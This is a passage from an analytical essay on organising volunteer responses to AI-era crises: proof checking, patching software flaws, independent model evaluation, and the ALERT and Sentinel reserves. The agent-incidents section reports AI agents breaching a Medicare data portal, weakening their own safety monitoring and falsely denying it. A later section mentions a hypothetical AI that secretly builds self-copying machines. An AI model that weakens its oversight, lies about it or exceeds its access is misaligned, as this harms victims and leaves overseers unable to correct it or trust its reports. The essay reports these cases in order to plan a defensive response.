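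The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the total. The actual error rate may be higher, because one day is enough time to spot a few mistakes but too little to referee hundreds of papers.

Computer-checkable proofs saved a great deal of this work. The Xena Project, which promotes them, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, so it rejects any proof with a sign error that matters. It also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

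Suppose a specialist takes 20 hours to referee an ordinary paper but only one hour to compare a formal statement with the problem it claims to solve. Refereeing all 722 papers would take 14,440 hours. If about 325 have checked code, the total falls to:

**325 × 1 + 397 × 20 = 8,265 hours**

The code would save about 43% of the work, and nearly all the remaining hours would go to the papers without it. The hours per paper are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A laboratory that wants outsiders to check its claims should publish them in a form a program can test.

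No organised group of volunteers seems to have formed to check the rest. The work would be easy to divide, since one person can check a paper on geometry while another checks one on number theory. But it needs specialists, so 10,000 willing programmers would have been little use for the 397 papers without code. Some of the programmers could have helped translate those proofs into code, perhaps using AI to write it, because the proof checker would then have verified the result.

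### When an agent acts in somebody else's system

Volunteers could at least read the mathematics, but they could see almost nothing of OpenAI's agent incidents as they happened. Fortune reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned of many of these cases three to five months after they happened.

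The delay also affected victims. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable. A volunteer group ready to help in June would not have known there was a breach to respond to.

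On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News quotes the company as saying it had no satisfying explanation. Outside researchers could suggest one, but they couldn't test it without access to the model and the records of its actions.

There was no apparent volunteer response to these incidents, and it is hard to see what one could have achieved at the time. Once incidents are published, volunteers can fairly easily keep a useful public log of them. Each entry would list its sources and the dates when the incident happened, when the victim learned of it and when it was published. A second person could check an entry in minutes. Unlike any single report, the log would show whether companies were getting quicker at telling people.

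A larger incident would leave more evidence for outsiders to find. If an agent were breaking into hundreds of organisations, many system administrators would have traces of it in their own records. A trusted interface body could ask them to look for the same signs and compare their answers privately, much as the CTI League passed warnings to hospitals. This is a guess, since no such crisis has happened. It would work only if someone first published the signs to look for, and the administrators would need to work for the affected organisations or have their permission.

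Volunteers shouldn't attack the agent or the computers it runs on. Those computers may belong to another victim, and the attack could destroy records investigators need. Only the organisation that controls a computer can safely disconnect it.

### Judging a model that nobody outside can use

In a capability crisis, even highly skilled volunteers would lack access to the models involved. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) needed about a month to place its first 70 volunteers, so volunteers organised in the same way would have arrived after the pause ended.

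The companies have instead admitted a few outsiders in advance. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

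OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay is usually a reasonable condition of access, but in a crisis lasting three weeks, the public might read the warning after the company had made its decision.

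Volunteers have none of these rights, and there are good reasons not to grant them in an emergency. Someone with an employee's access might steal the model or reveal how to misuse it. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking something serious, the chance of a leak would be 6% with six people and, with 100 people, the same 63% as for the PHP suppliers. The evaluators also have to learn the company's systems, which takes time from the staff dealing with the crisis.

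This leaves the public depending on a few people chosen by agreement with the companies they examine. Volunteers can reduce that dependence a little by comparing an evaluator's report with the company's statements, asking publicly about missing tests, and repeating some of the tests on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

Open-weight testing is the closest that volunteers could get to examining a laboratory's model. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who runs 100 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If 300 people each run ten different tests, the chance that somebody sees it is:

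**1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%**

A single program could also run 3,000 tests, so volunteers would mostly contribute different ideas about what to try. They should publish their settings and full results so that others can repeat the tests, but report anything dangerous privately first. If an open model behaves badly, that is a reason to look for the same behaviour in the laboratory's unreleased model. Good results on an open model are only weak evidence that the unreleased model is safe, because it may be much more capable.

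Volunteers can't help to contain a model or stop it running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Extra labour makes no difference at that speed, but somebody still has to notice the danger and have the authority to give the order.

### Verdicts on eleven tasks

The table applies the five questions to work from all three crises. "Partly" usually means the answer depends on how the organisers set up the task.

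| Task | Public facts? | Divisible? | Checkable? | Reversible? | In time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging published incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Open to anyone |
| Helping people install a released fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Good, through organisations people trust |
| Writing plain-language guidance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good, if an expert checks it first |
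| Testing open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good, with private reporting of dangers |
| Checking published technical claims | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Good for specialists, or with proof code |
| Reproducing unpublished security reports | No | Yes | Yes | No, if they leak | Yes | Vetted volunteers only |
| Writing a fix for a secret flaw | No | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Maintainers, with help they already know |
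| Tracing an agent across outside systems | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Affected organisations and vetted specialists |
| Examining an unreleased model | No | Partly | Partly | No, if it leaks | Only if arranged before | Evaluators with existing access |
| Containing an unreleased model | No | No | No | No | No | The laboratory's own staff |
| Ordering a halt | No | No | No | Partly | No | Company leaders or a government |

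The first five tasks got better verdicts mainly because they all start from public information. A company or government could therefore make more of the work suitable for volunteers by publishing more. If OpenAI had released details of the Medicare breach in June, specialists could have looked for similar traces elsewhere that month.

Writing guidance takes more care than its place in the table suggests. In October people copied the wrong PHP setting from one another, and a correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the first version. A group writing for the public should work from the official notice, test each instruction on a real system, and put the time of the last change at the top, as Geniar did when writing a guide.

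Volunteers who help people install a fix may also meet distrust, because a stranger who phones a dentist's office and offers to secure its server sounds like a scammer. The dentist has more reason to trust someone from the local library, a professional association or the company that set up the computers. Volunteers should avoid asking for passwords and let the owner type the commands.

### Would AI agents make volunteers unnecessary?

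AI can now do much of the work that volunteers did in earlier crises. Today's models could translate text messages from Haiti, trace roads, build VaccinateCA's first website and copy most of the COVID Tracking Project's numbers. They can start immediately and run day and night for months. An organiser who can rent 1,000 AI agents may therefore see no reason to recruit as many volunteers.

She would mostly be right about simple labour. A future surge will probably need far fewer people to type, translate or write ordinary code, and giving volunteers work that a program does better would waste their time.

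But agents help only when their output is quick to check, because they multiply the gain or loss from each piece of work. Suppose each piece saves the host 15 minutes and takes an expert six minutes to check. By the earlier rule that one expert hour is worth three volunteer hours, the check counts as 18 minutes, so the host loses three minutes per piece. The host loses half an hour if a volunteer makes 10 pieces, and five hours if the volunteer uses an agent to make 100. If checking takes only one minute, the host gains 12 minutes per piece, or 20 hours from 100 pieces.

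AI can do some of the checking too. PHP's security team uses a restricted OpenAI model to test whether reported attacks work and to group reports with the same cause. Daubois says a person still decides every verdict and writes or reviews every patch. The team may hand over more of this work to the model later, but for now it wants a person who can explain the decision and answer for it if it is wrong.

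Independent checks are especially important in a crisis about AI. An agent that weakened its own monitoring and denied it is not a reliable source on what it did, and people may not believe a company whose only evidence of safety comes from its own models. Checks by people outside the company, using different tools, are more convincing and less likely to share the same error. Ten copies of one model may all misread a page in the same way, as human checkers did with misleading test counts.

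If 300 volunteers paste a question into the same chatbot and report its answer, they have supplied roughly one opinion. An organiser who wants independent checks should ask some volunteers to use different models and others to do the job by hand.

Local knowledge is a stronger reason to keep people involved. An agent could find out that a nursing home's medication system runs on PHP, but the nurse on duty knows whether the home has paper records, which residents need medicine that evening and who to call if the system stays off. Some of this isn't written down anywhere. An agent could phone and ask, but hundreds of other agents could do the same, and after ten automated calls the nurse may hang up.

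The need for trust and local knowledge is a convincing reason to involve people, but not to involve thousands of them. One respected person in each town may be more useful than 500 strangers online, and the people with the best local knowledge often already work in the affected hospital or school.

Agents may also widen the gap between volunteers and insiders. PHP's team got access to the restricted OpenAI model through a programme for approved defenders, and its earlier access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos came mostly through personal connections. A group of strangers formed overnight would have neither the approval nor the connections. It could use public models, and Chainguard's quick discovery suggests these can be very capable, although Lorenc didn't name the one his company used.

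A crisis could also take those tools away. If a company had to shut down a faulty model, every volunteer project that depended on it would stop at once. This hasn't happened to a volunteer surge, but the Turkish mappers had a similar problem when the authorities restricted Twitter. A group that relies on agents should keep an open-weight model on its own computers and make sure a few people can still do the essential work without any model.

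## Arranging a volunteer response in advance

Before a crisis starts, a group has to set up its spare model and most of the other things it will depend on. Jan Kulveit came to this view after his forecasting group, EpidemicForecasting (EpiFor), had to improvise almost everything during the pandemic. In spring 2022 he and Gavin Leech published a series of essays proposing a reserve of skilled people who would leave their normal work in an emergency. Several people have since tried to build one, but none has stayed operational.

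### The case for a reserve

Kulveit and Leech were writing for longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Their *Hinges and crises* (2022) starts from the view that this century may shape the future unusually strongly. If so, a few months or years will probably matter far more than the rest, and some of those periods will look like crises to the people living through them. In *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), they argue that the best chance to influence such a period may come while it is happening, because by then it is clearer what would help and powerful people are making actual decisions. The effects can also last for decades, like the habit of wearing face masks in countries that had SARS.

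Donald Hobson, commenting on *Hinges and crises*, described a decisive period that nobody would notice. In his scenario, a researcher runs what looks like an ordinary AI project, but the program turns out to be far more intelligent than people and secretly builds machines that copy themselves. The crisis is over before outsiders know about it. Kulveit replied that he thought this less likely than some people did, and listed slower possibilities, including a cybersecurity AI that causes a major disaster and prompts the world to react.

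Kulveit and Leech accept that the lessons of COVID-19 apply best when a crisis lasts for weeks or longer and is at least partly visible. The PHP emergency of October 2026 was visible, since website owners everywhere knew about it within days. But the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach three months late, so a volunteer reserve could easily miss the start of a crisis.

A reserve that waits for something resembling a disaster would also miss decisive periods that look ordinary. Haydn Belfield, commenting on the proposal, said that the quick group efforts he knew of had often begun when a government announced a new law or strategy.

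Kulveit and Leech also argue that people who are good at research may be bad at acting in a crisis. They thought their own community was used to projects lasting years and had little practice at deciding and acting within days. *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) gives an example. Members of the American rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason, were right about masks very early. Some were only a few introductions away from senior health officials, but the community did little to change US policy. Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer, did much better with a campaign for home-made masks. Most Czechs began wearing them within about a week, and he then promoted the idea abroad.

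These examples show that being right isn't enough, but they aren't evidence that training would help. Ludwig hadn't trained for a pandemic, and VaccinateCA's volunteers had never rehearsed together. Kulveit and Leech say EpiFor was effective only because its core members already knew each other. They also believe it would have done much better if the team had practised together and settled its differences over management beforehand, which is plausible but untested.

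Kulveit and Leech rejected a full-time team because the people they most wanted would lose too much by sitting and waiting. They instead proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people, each more than 90% likely to be free at two days' notice, with a yearly exercise of 7 to 14 days.

A standing team of 40 would cost $6 million a year if each person cost $150,000. Exercises for 40 reservists would take 280 to 560 days of their time, worth about $190,000 to $380,000 at the same rate, assuming 220 working days a year. The reserve would be far cheaper, even with a few permanent staff.

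It is also less dependable. Suppose two reservists share a rare skill. If each has a 90% chance of coming, the chance that at least one comes is 99%, but if the real figure is 50%, it falls to 75%. Even 75% is too high if one person's absence makes the other's more likely. That could happen in an AI crisis, because the employers of AI security specialists would all need them in the same week.

### What became of ALERT

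Kulveit and Leech called their proposed reserve ALERT, the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team. During 2022 it had a board and a list of about 40 volunteers, but no staff. In an October update, Leech said it had seed funding and 50 candidate reservists, and that after 30 interviews and trials it was well on the way to hiring a director.

The effort didn't last, and in late 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere appealed for money to revive the idea. In Manifund's *ALERT*, he wrote that everyone who had taken it up since had given up. He thought the theory was good enough and the hard part was carrying it out. Joel Becker, who offered $5,000, worried that somebody would raise the alarm and nobody would respond.

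Sempere's project became Sentinel, which has a team of forecasters to spot catastrophes and a reserve to act on their warnings. In 2024 Sempere reported that the reserve had some competent people and had held a trial run when Iran attacked Israel. But he was much more confident in Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than in its ability to do anything about it.

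Sentinel's *Emergency response team* says the group prefers reservists without traditional jobs, whom it calls "capable strays". This partly solves the problem of employers needing the same people. However, people without an employer are less likely to have current access to a hospital or an AI company, and a reserve needs some members with that access.

In November 2025 Rai Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, described the old reserve team as too limited and hard to expand. They wanted an alert system that anyone could join, which would ask volunteers at sign-up what they could do and contact the right ones in a crisis. Their budget for emergency response was:

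| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response, per year | $150,000 |
| Emergency fund | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |
| **Total** | **$425,000** |

Nobody had funded any of this, and Sentinel had put less effort into emergency response that year for lack of money. In July 2026, its website still listed nine people in a "somewhat inactive" response team and said the group might want someone to lead it. Sentinel's forecasters were publishing weekly briefs in June, but none of the posts it had listed by then had a title announcing an alert system.

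ALERT found 50 candidates within six months, but it lacked somebody to run it through years without an emergency, and funders willing to pay for that. Kulveit and Leech had expected something like this, since EpiFor was often short of project managers who also understood research. An alert system makes volunteers easier to find, but it doesn't supply a manager or an organisation that wants their help.

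### What to arrange, in order

The organisers should begin with the hosts, the organisations that volunteers would help, because their needs determine what volunteers do. For a wave of software flaws, the hosts might be an association of clinics, a school network and some small web-hosting companies. Each should say in writing what help it would accept and name a person who will answer the phone at night, because a general promise to welcome volunteers is of little use if the person who made it can't be reached.

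Both sides need to trust the interface body before the crisis, as British scientists trusted the Royal Society before RAMP. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a computer security group, already has some of the right experience. Its *ISC History and Overview* describes an all-volunteer team that judges whether a possible internet attack is real, passes its findings to internet providers, and can request an immediate email to 100,000 subscribers. An existing body like this could start matching volunteers to hosts sooner than a new one, which would first have to earn a reputation.

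Somebody at the interface body also has to decide when to call people in. Kulveit and Leech want a fairly low threshold in one part of their proposal and a high one in another. Both make sense if a few people investigate every serious warning and call in the rest only when a host confirms that it needs them.

The hosts and the interface body can then write the tasks. Unvetted volunteers can do work that passes the five questions in the previous section, especially the one about public facts. Each task needs short instructions, an example of finished work and a test that shows whether a volunteer's work is right. If a newcomer can't start after ten minutes of reading, the task will take up experts' time during the crisis.

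Some jobs will still require more trust in the volunteers, and organisers can do most of the vetting in advance. South Dakota's Statewide Emergency Registry of Volunteers records people's skills and licences so that officials can quickly check their credentials in a disaster. The wildfire-alert service Watch Duty interviews its volunteers, checks their backgrounds and trains them, according to its *Help Protect Communities*. A technical reserve could do the same for volunteers who will see private information.

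The rules for checking volunteers' work should specify who approves each kind of work and how many pieces a reviewer can handle in an hour. The organisers can use that rate to calculate how many volunteers to call. Without it, they will probably call everyone.

Legal cover has to protect volunteers as well as the organization that runs the reserve. The San Francisco Police Department has a volunteer reserve, also named ALERT but unrelated to Kulveit and Leech's, whose members sign a waiver before non-emergency events. The waiver protects the police and the city if a volunteer gets hurt, but a waiver like this wouldn't protect a volunteer whose instructions crashed a clinic's appointment system. She would need insurance and the clinic's written permission to help.

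Money can take longer to arrange than people. An individual donor, Tim Telleen-Lawton, paid for EpiFor's early work, but the group couldn't get later funding through its university in time. Kulveit and Leech therefore wanted a dormant organisation that could already hire people and receive money, preferably in several countries. Their *Different forms of capital* (2022) calls the ability to turn people and money into useful work "structural capital". Sentinel's proposed $100,000 fund would be available within 24 hours. For a response that mostly needs phone lines and insurance, $10,000 might be enough, provided two named people can spend it without a meeting.

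Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* (2025) describes an AI tool that Sentinel built for fictional crises. The tool could help people practise decisions, but it can't show whether a real clinic will answer the phone. A better drill would be to ask reservists, without warning, to help the hosts' members install an ordinary monthly update, and to count how many reservists are working two days later. Regular practice matters too. The San Francisco Police Department says volunteers in the police reserve must complete at least eight deployments a year to stay active.

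Finally, the organisers should agree when to stop. They might finish when every organisation on the hosts' list has had a call, or after seven days unless a host asks for more. They should pause at once if reviewers find errors in, say, more than one piece of work in ten.

### The first 72 hours

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI models have found serious flaws in eight widely used programs, and the developers release all the fixes on a Tuesday morning. Three hosts together list 4,000 members that run their own servers and have no technical staff. The interface body alerts 600 registered volunteers, and 300 say they can work six hours a day.

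The table shows how they might spend the first three days.

| Hours after release | People at work | Job | Organisations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 coordinators | Confirm the official notices, phone the hosts, alert volunteers | 0 |
| 2–6 | 8 writers and 8 testers | Write one guide per program and try every command | 0 |
| 6–24 | 60 callers and 6 reviewers | Help the clinics where a break-in could hurt patients | 360 |
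| 24–48 | 200 callers and 20 reviewers | Work through the rest of the list | 1,200 |
| 48–72 | 200 callers and 20 reviewers | Continue, and call back anyone whose update failed | 1,200 |

A caller spends an hour on each organisation, including finding the right person, talking them through the update and recording the version number. A reviewer takes six minutes to check the record, so one reviewer can keep up with ten callers. AI agents could draft the update guides and sort the list of organisations, but a person tests each command before a caller uses it.

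After three days the volunteers have reached 2,760 organisations, or 69% of the list, and could reach the rest in just over one more day. The 80 or so volunteers without a shift replace people who drop out.

Attackers would be faster than the volunteers, whose first call comes six hours after the fixes, so some organisations will already have intruders. A security digest by Bassill for the week of 5 October 2026 reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Atlassian's workplace software within two hours of the publication of a working attack. Installing the update doesn't remove an intruder, so a caller who sees signs of a break-in should stop and pass the case to a professional the host has named. If callers found such signs in 2% of cases, the hosts would need professionals for about 55 break-ins in three days.

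### If reviewers or hosts are missing

Now suppose that only 5 of the 20 reviewers turn up on the second and third days. They can check 300 records a day, while the callers produce 1,200. By hour 72 there are 1,800 unchecked records, which would take the reviewers another six days even if every caller stopped. If 5% of the updates failed, about 90 of the organisations in that backlog think they are safe when they aren't. Adding more callers would make the backlog longer.

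The organisers could cut the number of callers to 50 so that the reviewers can keep up, but this would reduce the calls by three-quarters. A better solution is to promote to reviewer 15 callers who made no mistakes on the first day and whom a trusted member can vouch for. The remaining 185 callers would reach 1,110 organisations a day, only 90 fewer than planned, and 20 reviewers could check them all. The organisers have to write this rule beforehand, because during the crisis the reviewers will be too busy to discuss who qualifies.

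The plan depends even more on the hosts. If each of the three has a 70% chance of answering, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one answers is 97%. In a real emergency their failures may not be independent, because all three may be dealing with their own broken systems.

Without a host, the callers have no list of organisations to call and nobody to introduce them. They could look for vulnerable servers themselves and phone the owners. But if 80% of organisations accept help after an introduction and 10% accept it from a stranger, the same 2,760 calls would help 276 organisations instead of 2,208. Criminals could make the same calls, and members would have no host to tell them which callers were genuine.

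Nobody should start phoning until a host has answered. The writers and testers can still publish their guides for anyone who finds them, and the coordinators can keep trying the hosts. If no host answers by the end of the first day, the organisers should send everybody else home, having used one shift from 20 people instead of three days from more than 200.
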